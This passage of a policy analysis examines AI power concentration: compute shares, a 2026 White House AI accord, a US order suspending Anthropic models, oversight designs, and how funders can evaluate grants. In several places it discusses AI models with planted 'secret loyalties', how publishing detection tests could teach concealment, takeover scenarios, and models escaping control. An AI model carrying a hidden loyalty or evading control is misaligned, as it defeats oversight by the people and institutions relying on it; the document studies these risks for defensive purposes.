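Several developments by the end of 2028 would make one reading more convincing:

| Evidence | Would favour the optimists | Would favour the pessimists |
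|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of operating compute | Below 30% | Above 50% |
| The five largest American owners' share of compute | Falls back towards 63% | Rises above 80% |
| New frontier developers | At least one succeeds without computing from a rival | None succeeds, and some existing ones drop out |
| Price of a given level of ability | Keeps falling even when chips are scarce | Stops falling while developers' margins rise |
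| Loss of a major computing supplier | The developer replaces it within months | The developer falls out of the leading group |
| Best unreleased models | Public models match them within a few months | They stay ahead of public models for a year or more |

The first two thresholds are rough. A share of 30 per cent would mean that OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly stopped gaining on other users of compute, while 50 per cent would slightly exceed Epoch AI's illustration. The successful newcomer would be stronger evidence than either, because it would show that the barriers can be overcome. One company's failure would be weaker evidence, because badly run companies also fail in competitive markets.

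Unreleased models are the hardest to track. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and Kaplan then published Anthropic's. These records include unreleased models, so regular updates would give outsiders some idea of how far the leading companies' unreleased models are ahead of the ones they sell. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in later training, which includes much of its skill at coding and science.

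Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs and how developers divide their compute. If every leading developer did this, outsiders could see whether one was automating its research much faster than the others. Independent evaluators would still need to check the figures, and the companies have a strong reason to withhold some of them. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which suggests it considers this information valuable to keeping its lead.

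## Does restraining companies hand power to governments?

The powers that let government officials stop an AI company from misusing a model also let them influence what the company does with it. An agency that can delay a release can demand favours in return for approval, and an inspector who sees an unreleased model learns how the police could use it. Without such oversight, though, executives answer mainly to shareholders, and at some companies the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes.

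### Which danger is greater

Suppose a company has a 4 per cent chance of seriously abusing its models over ten years. A new agency would cut that to 1 per cent but add a 2 per cent chance that officials abuse the agency's powers. The total risk would fall from 4 to about 3 per cent, which seems worthwhile if both kinds of abuse are equally harmful. But if abuse by officials would do three times as much harm, expected harm would rise from 4 units to 7 (1 + 3 × 2). Requiring a judge's approval might cut the risk of abuse by officials to 0.5 per cent, which would bring expected harm down to 2.5. So people who agree that companies are dangerous can still disagree about the agency, because they differ on how much harm officials would do or how well judges would restrain them.

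People who fear the state more than companies point out that it controls police, soldiers and prisons, and that citizens can't leave it as easily as customers can switch AI companies. If AI agents replace the officials who might refuse an abusive order, a company that refuses to supply the model becomes a more important check on the government. Longview Philanthropy worries that governments might pressure developers or make secret agreements with them, and wants outside analysts to watch for both.

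People who fear the companies more than governments reply that voters can at least remove a government. The public does not elect an AI company's board, and people who never bought its products have no say in what it builds. Wheeler writes in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself," and he sees the question as whether the companies or democratic institutions will write the rules. Secrecy strengthens his case, because a company's own staff may be the only people who know what its best model can do.

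Corporate and government power can also merge. In the 80,000 Hours scenario of a national AI council, officials and executives jointly run all American AI development. The leading company gets only three of the nine seats, but the other members rely on its systems for information. The company gradually takes control of the council, even though the government appears to be in charge.

There seems to be more reason to fear the state when it uses AI itself, as in policing and war, because it can back abuses with force, and more reason to fear companies when the state only regulates them. Government oversight is also far safer in countries where courts can overrule the executive and elections can replace it.

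### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. Trump made the term official by executive order the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceX.

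The one-page document has four layers (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the reports. The original text had no timetable, but the companies agreed dates with the administration on 3 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

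| Promise | Deadline | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The company's staff |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | An outsider whom the company hires |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The company |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The company |
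| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Independent directors |

The last promise is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. An independent committee may also have little independence in practice. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

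Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its pledges are voluntary and nobody has legal power to enforce them. The government's AI task force tracks the companies' progress. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair. A company that missed a deadline would break no law, but it would disappoint an administration that can investigate it, stop buying from it or restrict its exports. That gives officials some leverage, and no published rule governs how they use it.

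Critics think the companies gained more from the accord than the government did. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that they remain free to decide how much oversight they face. One of the companies also seems to have written the terms. According to Semafor and Politico accounts relayed by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. He then circulated a draft, and Huang helped win support for it. Signatories can now cite the accord when Congress considers something stricter.

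The accord leaves room for future "laws or regulations", and the people involved disagree about whether it makes them less urgent. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord also does little to shut out competitors. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though they sent leaders to the lunch where the others agreed to it, and there is no penalty for staying out.

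The accord is poor evidence that oversight hands power to the state, because it contains so little oversight. It also leaves half the problem unaddressed, since none of its four layers limits what the government does with the companies' models.

### What governments have already done to Anthropic

The American government got two frontier models shut down without a new AI law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic then disabled them for everyone, including Americans. It did so because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a note to clients titled *AI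 Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

The models' hacking ability may have justified the order, but the government did not publish the text. *Just Security*'s "Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic 'Export Controls Directive'" had to rely on Anthropic's description, in which the order cited "national security authorities". Outsiders therefore could not tell whether officials were responding to a real danger, overreacting or punishing a company they disliked. By the start of September, Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model to the public, so the shutdown did not keep the company out of the market for long.

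This episode is good evidence for people who fear the state, because a single department withdrew a product worldwide without a vote in Congress or a judge's approval. Anthropic still said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In an earlier dispute, the Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei refused to give up these exceptions. He argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own. He also noted that the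 department had made contradictory threats, to label Anthropic a security risk and to use emergency powers to compel its help because Claude was essential to national security.

The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would also restrict defence contractors' use of Claude. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Both rulings were interim and did not settle who was right. Amodei later signed the White House accord alongside Trump, but it does not deal with either of Anthropic's exceptions.

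Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations has some merit. The company's executives wrote the two exceptions and could have dropped them without asking anyone. But a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere, and the department did. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. OpenAI's published account ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but it also accepted use for all lawful purposes, so the protection depends more on what the law allows. The power to penalise a company through its other customers is more dangerous than the power to cancel its contract. Cancellation leaves the company free to refuse the government's terms, while the penalty warns every other supplier not to refuse them.

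### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators might be able to monitor a company without giving government officials control of it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six of METR's staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

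Redactions can matter a great deal even without a veto, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. METR could at least tell readers how much the company had removed, so they could give the conclusion less weight. A delay can also weaken a report. If a company releases a new model every three months, a report that arrives three months late describes a model customers have already stopped using.

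Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator and have legal authority to demand documents, while METR depends on access that Anthropic chose to grant. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so a president would gain little by taking control of it, but it also cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. METR works inside both companies, so both would lose a watchdog if it lost its funding or its independence.

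### Designs that could restrain both

Law-following AI and shared command of weapons, described earlier, are meant to stop an abusive order when someone gives it. The designs below apply to the institutions around the model. Each of these designs can be switched off, and it matters how many people would have to cooperate to do so.

| Design | Who could switch it off | What would make that harder |
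|---|---|---|
| Contracts with public red lines | The government, by changing supplier, or the company, by waiving a term | A law that imposes the same limits on every supplier |
| Oversight split between legislature, courts and inspectors general | A president who dismisses inspectors, with a compliant legislature | Powers that expire unless a judge renews them |
| AI logs kept as official records | The head of the agency, by disabling or classifying them | A second copy outside the agency |
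| Independent auditors | The company that pays them or the agency that approves them | Pay from a common fund and fixed terms |
| Compute spread over several democracies | The host government, the data centre's owner or the country that supplies the chips | Local ownership and local copies of models |

Longview suggests that companies decide in advance which systems they will supply to governments, on what conditions, and which publicly visible events would change those decisions. For example, a contract might suspend a surveillance tool if a court ruled the programme unlawful. That answers part of Hegseth's objection, since the suspension would depend on the court's ruling rather than the company's judgment. Publishing the conditions also makes it harder for either side to drop a limit quietly.

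One company's refusal to do certain work achieves little if a rival will do it. If six suppliers each have an 80 per cent chance of refusing under pressure, and they decide independently, the chance that all six refuse is about 26 per cent. They could promise one another to refuse, but an agreement between rivals to withhold a product raises the antitrust problem discussed earlier. A ban passed by the legislature would avoid both problems and leave the decision to elected representatives.

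**Divided oversight.** A better version of the June order would let the Commerce Department suspend a model immediately, but only for 14 days. The department would have to send its evidence at once to an inspector general (an official who investigates misconduct inside the government) and to members of both parties on a congressional committee. After 14 days the suspension would lapse unless a judge had read the evidence and extended it. Officials could still act quickly in an emergency, and the company would not have to sue the government, a powerful customer, to get a hearing.

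Inspectors general are the weakest part of this arrangement. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, days after taking office. A judge is much harder to remove, which is a reason to have the judge decide on the suspension and the inspector mainly supply information.

It also matters what happens when officials do nothing. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, call the June order a "kill switch" and want Congress to hold export controls to the same standards as other AI rules. They would require every frontier model to have a government licence based on an independent audit. Approval would be automatic a set time after the company submitted its audit, so officials could not block a model by ignoring it. But a hostile legislature could easily disable this system by cutting the agency's staff until nobody could read the audits, since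 every model would then be approved.

The person whose conduct an AI log would reveal may also control the computer that stores it. A national archive or court could hold an encrypted second copy, with numbered entries so that a deletion would leave a visible gap. A government agency could still order staff to use an unlogged system. To catch that, inspectors would need to compare the logs with the model supplier's bills, which show how much the agency used the model.

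Illinois has enacted the first American law requiring annual outside audits of the largest models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would also require audits. Beier and MacCarthy want the government to approve the auditors, which would stop a company from choosing a friendly auditor but let officials remove one they dislike. It would help to separate the jobs, with one body writing the standards and another approving auditors for fixed terms. Companies could also pay into a common fund instead of paying their own auditor.

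In 2026, AI companies offered the G7, a group of large democracies, a shared role in writing AI standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the companies know the technology best but also have the most to gain from weak standards.

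If the world's AI computing power were spread across several allied democracies, as Longview proposes, a president who seized every data centre in America would still face other governments with strong AI of their own. But a data centre's location doesn't determine who controls it, because American companies own AI hardware abroad and design most of the chips.

The June order shows that owning a data centre does not guarantee access to the model running in it. If a French ministry had been using Claude Fable 5 in a data centre outside Paris, it would have lost the model when the US government sent its letter to Anthropic, even if France owned the building and supplied the electricity. An open-weight model in the same data centre would have kept working, though it would have been weaker and France could not easily have replaced the chips.

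## How to judge whether a grant or policy has worked

To judge whether a grant or policy has reduced the concentration of power, evaluators have to find out whether people can now refuse, remove or replace a powerful company or official they could not before. A French ministry with its own data centre, for example, could report how many chips it had bought and how many staff used them, and still depend on the US government for access to its AI models.

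### Why success is hard to see

Funders who worry about the worst outcome, a lasting takeover, have to look for earlier signs that a safeguard is working, such as whether an army's drones now need several people's approval before they can operate inside the country. A takeover is rare and may happen only once. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of one from 5 to 4 per cent. The most likely result is still that no takeover happens. By the usual statistical rules, an observer would need about 6,700 worlds with the safeguard and another 6,700 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

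Many people also push for the same change at once. If European authorities open an investigation into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, each of the ten civil society groups that asked for one could claim credit. But rival chipmakers may have complained too, and officials may have followed the American inquiry.

Power removed from one part of the industry can reappear in another. A regulator might force cloud companies to sell their stakes in model developers, and the cloud companies might then regain the same influence through ten-year computing contracts. An evaluator who checked only shareholdings would wrongly record a success. Evaluators should therefore keep tracking the company that lost power, and examine the layers of the supply chain above and below the one the remedy changed.

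### Outputs, intermediate results and outcomes

An output is something the project itself produces. An intermediate result is a change in what other people do because of the project. An outcome is a change in who can decide or refuse. Three hypothetical grants show the difference.

| Grant | Output | Intermediate result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: easier switching between clouds | A standard contract and software for moving data | Public agencies adopt the contract, and exit fees fall | Small AI developers leave providers that treat them badly, or get better terms by threatening to |
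| Open models: a medical version of an open model | The model, with instructions for running it | Hospitals use it every day | A hospital whose closed supplier doubles its price switches within weeks, with no loss of quality |
| Audits: a test for secret loyalties | A published method | Developers let auditors see their training records | Auditors find a compromised model, and the army refuses to use it |

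Funders can count outputs, such as reports, within months. Longview Philanthropy wants projects to produce something useful in months rather than years because AI changes so fast. This is sensible because a project that produces nothing in its first year will rarely achieve anything later. But if a team knows its funder counts reports, it may write reports that nobody uses.

The results of a grant or policy often become clear only when something tests them. A price increase shows whether a hospital is independent of its AI supplier, and an army learns whether its auditors are independent when they reject a model that the generals want. A funder can sometimes arrange such a test. For example, it could pay the hospital to do without its closed model for a week and record what goes wrong.

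### How economists measured the Bell settlement

The effects of one old antitrust remedy are unusually clear. In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, which ran most American telephone services, to separate it from Western Electric, its equipment-making subsidiary. Bell's telephone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which had more than 90 per cent of the market. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell's laboratories, lobbied against the separation, and the Secretary of Defense wrote that it would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". An AI company might make a similar argument today.

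The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied whether other inventors then built more on Bell's work. They counted citations, because a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They compared Bell's patents with other owners' patents from the same year and technical class that had the same number of citations before the lawsuit. In a 2017 working-paper version, they compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others. The averages below follow from their estimates and leave out citations by a patent's own owner.

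| Citations per patent per year | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Similar patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.020 |

After Bell's patents became free to license, citations of them fell by a quarter, because old patents attract fewer citations than new ones. Citations of similar patents fell further. If Bell's had fallen as much, each patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year. Each received 0.020 more than that, an increase of 17 per cent. Comparing only Bell's citations before and after the change would have suggested that free licensing harmed innovation.

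This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path without the decree, as they did from 1949 to 1954. Watzinger and colleagues also looked at four large companies that gained nothing from the decree because they already had patent agreements with Bell. These companies did not start citing Bell's patents more, so a general boom in Bell's fields is unlikely to explain the increase. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for most of it. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, while everyone else's rose by about 6 per cent, too little to rule out chance.

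Citations began to rise in 1955, a year before the decree, probably because companies expected it. Bell expected it too, and started delaying its new patents until after the cut-off date so that it could still charge for them. An evaluator should therefore collect baseline figures before anyone announces a remedy.

The licences had very little effect in telecommunications, the market that the lawsuit was about. Manufacturers could now use Bell's inventions for free, but this was of little use because Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The government sued again in 1974, and that case ended with the break-up of Bell.

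The study has two limits. First, the decree also barred Bell from other industries, so newcomers there knew that Bell could never compete with them. This may have encouraged them as much as the free patents did. Second, patent citations measure invention rather than power. Judged only by innovation, the decree could be called a success, even though Bell's monopoly in telephone equipment survived it.

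The Bell case supports structural remedies for companies that control both a technology and the route to customers. Suppose a court made Nvidia license its CUDA software to other chipmakers for free. That would help AMD less if Nvidia also owned Hugging Face and made its own chips the default there. If Nvidia did not control the route to customers, the licence might be enough. One case from the 1950s isn't enough to decide between structural and conduct remedies, but few other arguments about that choice rest on a measured result.

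### What the Digital Markets Act changed

European authorities used choice screens for years without knowing whether they worked. From 2010, Microsoft had to show European Windows users a screen asking them to choose a web browser. Vasquez Duque (2026) writes in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* that competition specialists assumed for more than ten years that this had been effective. In the meantime, the authorities used choice screens again in a 2020 case about Google's Android, and lawmakers made them a prominent part of the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

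Since March 2024 the DMA has required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones. Better evidence now comes from *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026), which compared daily use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others.

| Increase in Firefox use due to the mandate | iPhones | Android phones |
|---|---|---|
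| First month | 12% | None |
| Average up to the end of 2025 | 60% | 6% |
| From the fifteenth month onwards | 113% | 12% |

The two systems differ mainly in who saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing users, while Google showed it mostly to people setting up a new or reset phone. Among Android users who saw a screen, Akesson and colleagues very roughly estimate the increase at 33 to 68 per cent. Design details also mattered. In December 2024 Apple showed the screen again to people who still used its Safari browser, and removed the button that let them put off the choice. The effect on iPhones grew from about 57 per cent in the ninth month to 98 per cent in the thirteenth. An evaluation that stopped after one month would have missed nearly all of this effect.

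These percentages are large partly because few people used Firefox to begin with. About 4.8 million copies were in use on European phones on an average day between 2022 and 2025. The long-run increase of 26 per cent for both systems together comes to roughly a million more copies, in an EU of about 450 million people. *Six Million Selections Later*, by Firefox's developer Mozilla, instead counts how often people picked Firefox on a choice screen. That count is an output, since some of those people would have used Firefox anyway and others seldom open it.

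Mozilla also supplied the data for the study and employs two of its authors. The data cover only Firefox, so they can't show how much Apple's and Google's own browsers lost. OSnews reports that the European Commission's two-year review of the DMA found that use of alternative browsers had soared. The study supports that claim for one browser, but it does not show that Apple or Google has lost much power.

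Another change under the DMA seems to have done nothing for competition. In January 2024 Google removed the clickable map from desktop search results in the EU, so that it no longer steered people to Google Maps. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* compares EU countries with others over the following year. It finds that searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21 per cent, because people who could no longer click on the map looked for Google Maps by name. Total visits to Google Maps did not change, and Bing Maps and other rivals did not gain.

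Google chose to comply this way. It could instead have listed rival maps beside its own or asked users to pick one. A campaign group that had pressed for the change could truthfully report that it had altered one of the world's most widely used products, even though users were no less dependent on Google.

The browser screens showed people alternatives and made them choose, whereas the change to maps only removed a shortcut. If regulators want people to have a real choice of AI agents on their phones, a similar screen would probably work better, especially if existing users see it too.

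### Dashboards, indices and compute shares

The studies of Bell and the DMA could compare patents or countries that a rule affected with others that it did not. There is no second AI industry to compare against, so researchers also propose indicators to track over time.

Market shares, the most obvious measure, have serious weaknesses. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) considers revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic. It concludes that comparable figures for the whole market are hard to get, and calls for more research, especially surveys. *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* (Hovenkamp, 2026) adds that digital market shares can shift abruptly, because many services are free and people can easily switch or use several at once. Profit margins are hard to use instead, because marginal costs are so low that even a company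 in fierce competition can have a high margin on each sale.

In *Special Issue*, which introduces the collection containing both articles, Schrepel and Auer (2026) warn that a company's share today may be a poor guide to its share next year. They prepared the collection with the International Center for Law & Economics, where Auer works and which has criticised the DMA. Their warning is a reason to doubt that a high share proves lasting power, but also to doubt that a lower share next year proves a policy has reduced that power.

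Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard of six indices. They cover market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Aoki, who works at Japan's competition authority, would give them different weights for different technologies and at different times. This is reasonable, because access to chips may matter most during a shortage and switching may matter most afterwards. But the weights can decide the result. Suppose all six indices stand at 50 out of 100, where a higher score means healthier competition, and two years later they stand as follows:

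| Index | Score after two years | Equal weights | Half the weight on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | 50 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Entry and scaling | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Innovation | 70 | 11.7 | 7 |
| Market mobility | 70 | 11.7 | 7 |
| Switching | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Access to strategic inputs | 20 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Total | | 55 | 41 |

Competition has improved from 50 to 55 with equal weights, but worsened to 41 with half the weight on inputs. Both could be fair readings of the same market, so a funder or agency using such a dashboard to judge a policy should publish the weights before the policy begins and report all six scores afterwards.

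Two of the Future of Life Institute's grants fund measures of political power. One supports the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative's index, which is meant to cover mature democracies as well as autocracies. The other supports Formation Research to create a benchmark for how much an AI system adds to the risk of "lock-in", in which a power structure becomes permanent. Shares of computing power, such as those Epoch AI estimates, are another possible measure.

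| Measure | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aoki's dashboard | Whether rivals can enter, grow and obtain what they need | Secret models, control inside a company, abuse by governments |
| Index of AI and autocracy | Whether governments are using AI to weaken checks on their power | Companies' own power, secret programmes, a coup between two editions |
| Lock-in assessment | Which systems and situations could make power permanent | Who will in fact control a system; nobody can check the forecasts for years |
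| Compute shares | Who could train and run the strongest models | Better methods, hidden or smuggled chips, who gives the orders |

An autocracy index would also have to separate AI's contribution from other causes, because many governments weaken courts and newspapers without AI. It could do this for tools like face recognition at protests, where investigators can trace what the police used. Doing so would be much harder if a ministry used a chatbot to draft its decrees.

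None of these measures would reliably have detected Larkfield, the hypothetical company with a secret model, because its market looks competitive, it is not a government, and it may not own many chips. An outside evaluator with access to its unreleased models could find the problem in a day. Public statistics work best for power that companies exercise openly, so funders who worry about hidden power should pay for access and inspection as well as indices.

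### What the funded projects have delivered

The Future of Life Institute has published summaries of nine of its 13 projects. Each summary describes what the project will do, and none reports a result.

| Project | What it promised | What would be evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Articles on how AI developers gain influence | A company or agency stops a practice that the articles exposed |
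| CalMatters and The Markup | Investigations, and tools to track lobbying and donations | A legislature changes a bill after learning who paid for it |
| Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative | A risk index for AI and autocracy | A government or funder changes a decision because of a score |
| Center for AI Safety | A call for research on safeguards in open models | A developer releases a model whose safeguards survive outside attacks |
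| Formation Research | Forecasts, threat models and a benchmark for lock-in | A developer changes a system that scored badly |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Guidance on national security in AI antitrust cases | An agency uses it to test a company's claim that a break-up would weaken the country |
| Mila | Simulations to test defences against manipulation | A defence works on a real social network |
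| OpenMined | A working demonstration of payment per query | AI companies pay, and owners who refuse them keep their bargaining power |
| Review of surveillance laws | A map of likely scenarios and weak points in the law | A legislature closes one of the gaps |

Nothing the institute has reported shows that its grants have affected the concentration of power. This is only weak evidence that they have failed, because the awards date from 2025 and projects can last up to three years, so most outcomes could not have appeared yet. Some grantees may also have published work that the institute has not listed. But they have had a year or more, which is long enough to publish articles, a first version of an index or a call for research. The institute requires interim reports before it pays each new instalment, so it probably knows more than it has told the public. Publishing short versions of those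 reports would take little work and would help other funders.

Some of the projects are also several steps away from any outcome. After the Center for AI Safety issues its call, for example, researchers still have to apply, invent a safeguard and persuade developers to use it.

The European AI & Society Fund is further along, as it has published its eight teams' findings, along with lessons for funders who want to run similar fellowships. These are useful, but the fund also calls for action by competition authorities and heads of state, and it does not report that any of them has acted because of the research.

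Funders could learn more by tracking the applicants they reject. Some of those who narrowly missed out on the European fund's grants were probably about as good as the winners. If most of them did the same work with someone else's money, the fund's grants made little difference. Eight winners are too few for firm conclusions, but a funder that tracked rejected applicants over five or six rounds would begin to see a pattern. It could also choose by lottery among applicants it could not rank, which would make the comparison fairer.

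80,000 Hours says of the field, "We don't know yet what works". Few people have tried anything, so an honest report of a failed project could be as useful as a modest success.

### Estimating the value of a grant

Funders still have to choose which grants to make before this evidence exists. They can estimate how much a grant would lower the risk of the worst outcome, for example. Suppose a team wants $300,000 to develop a better test for secret loyalties in AI models. The figures below are invented.

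1. The risk of a lasting takeover by a small group is 5 per cent.
2. Secret loyalties account for 10 per cent of that risk, or 0.5 percentage points.
3. A successful project would cut that part by 20 per cent, or 0.1 points.
4. The project has a 10 per cent chance of success, which makes the expected reduction 0.01 points.
5. Half of the benefit would have come about anyway, so the grant's own share is 0.005 points.

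The grant would therefore have a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a takeover. At $300,000 a grant, that is $6 billion for each takeover prevented. Most people would think this cheap for preventing a permanent dictatorship, and many would still think so at $60 billion, the price if the project's chance of success is 1 per cent. Because the harm is so large, almost any project with a plausible story looks worth funding by this calculation. It is more useful for comparing projects and for finding the assumption that most needs checking.

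Doubling any one of the five inputs doubles the answer, so the input people know least about adds the most uncertainty. The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are also invented, but they reflect how far informed people might disagree.

| Input | Range | Expected reduction in risk (percentage points) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a lasting takeover | 0.5–20% | 0.0005–0.02 | 40 |
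| Cut in the part addressed | 2–40% | 0.0005–0.01 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 3–30% | 0.0015–0.015 | 10 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 10–90% | 0.001–0.009 | 9 |
| Part of the risk addressed | 5–20% | 0.0025–0.01 | 4 |

The overall risk of a takeover matters most, but it is the same for every project that aims to prevent one. It helps a funder choose between this cause and another, such as preventing pandemics, but not between two projects on the concentration of power. For that choice, the most important input is how much a successful project would help. A funder can narrow the range of estimates at modest cost, for example by asking the team to try an early version of its test on models in which other researchers have planted a loyalty, to see how many the test detects.

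The answer would be about 290,000 times larger with all five inputs at the top of their ranges than with all five at the bottom, so anyone who gives a single figure without a range is greatly overstating what is known.

A 10 per cent chance of success also means that most grants will fail even if the funder chose well. Longview Philanthropy says it regularly supports projects that may not work out and expects many grantees to change direction. A funder can learn little from failures until there are many of them. If 13 independent projects each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance that none succeeds is about 25 per cent, so the Future of Life Institute should not conclude much if all 13 fail. With 30 such projects the chance is about 4 per cent, so if all 30 fail, the funder should start to doubt its original estimate.

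### When a grant makes things worse

A project can also increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that someone learns from the newly published test how to hide a loyalty better, and that this would raise that part of the risk by 20 per cent. If half of this harm would have happened anyway, publishing the test adds 0.001 percentage points to the expected risk, and the grant's net benefit falls from 0.005 to 0.004 percentage points.

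The harm may extend beyond the part of the problem that the project addresses. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the work raises the whole 5 per cent risk by a tenth, and half of that increase would again have happened anyway, the expected harm is 0.005 percentage points, which cancels the benefit. The chance of backfire deserves as much attention as the other inputs because only it can make the result negative.

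80,000 Hours warns that this work could give ambitious people ideas, set off a scramble for power, or stir up opposition from those who stand to gain from concentration. It recommends calmer language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and favours work that is hard to misuse. By that standard, CalMatters's lobbying tracker is fairly safe, while Formation Research's detailed threat models need more care. A funder could have an outside reviewer read such work before publication and keep the most dangerous parts private. But secrecy would make it harder for critics to find mistakes, so the funder should withhold as little as possible.

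An audit can also give false reassurance. If auditors certify a model without detecting its secret loyalty, an army may give it more authority than it would have given an uncertified one. Audit projects should publish how many planted loyalties their tests missed, and buyers should set limits on a model even after it passes.

A grant that helps officials restrain AI companies can also give those officials too much power. Longview Philanthropy asks applicants to consider such side effects, including whether their work could increase the risk from AI systems that seek power for themselves. For example, sharing a powerful model with more institutions could weaken its developer's advantage but give the model more chances to escape control.

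### Questions for a funder

Before making a grant, a funder should be able to answer these questions:

- Whose power over whom should fall, and where might it reappear?
- Which step in the theory of change is most likely to fail, and how soon will that be visible?
- Who else would pay for the work, and when?
- Which companies, countries or applicants will serve as the comparison, and who is collecting figures on them now?
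- Who could misuse the results, and who decides what stays private?
- What finding would persuade the funder to stop?

Afterwards, it should be able to answer these:

- Who acted differently, and what shows that the project was a reason?
- What happened to the comparison group over the same period?
- Can anyone now refuse, remove or replace a powerful company or official when they could not before, and has anyone tried?
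- Did the company or official keep control by another route?
- Has the change lasted beyond the end of the grant?
- Knowing all this, would the funder pay the same amount again?
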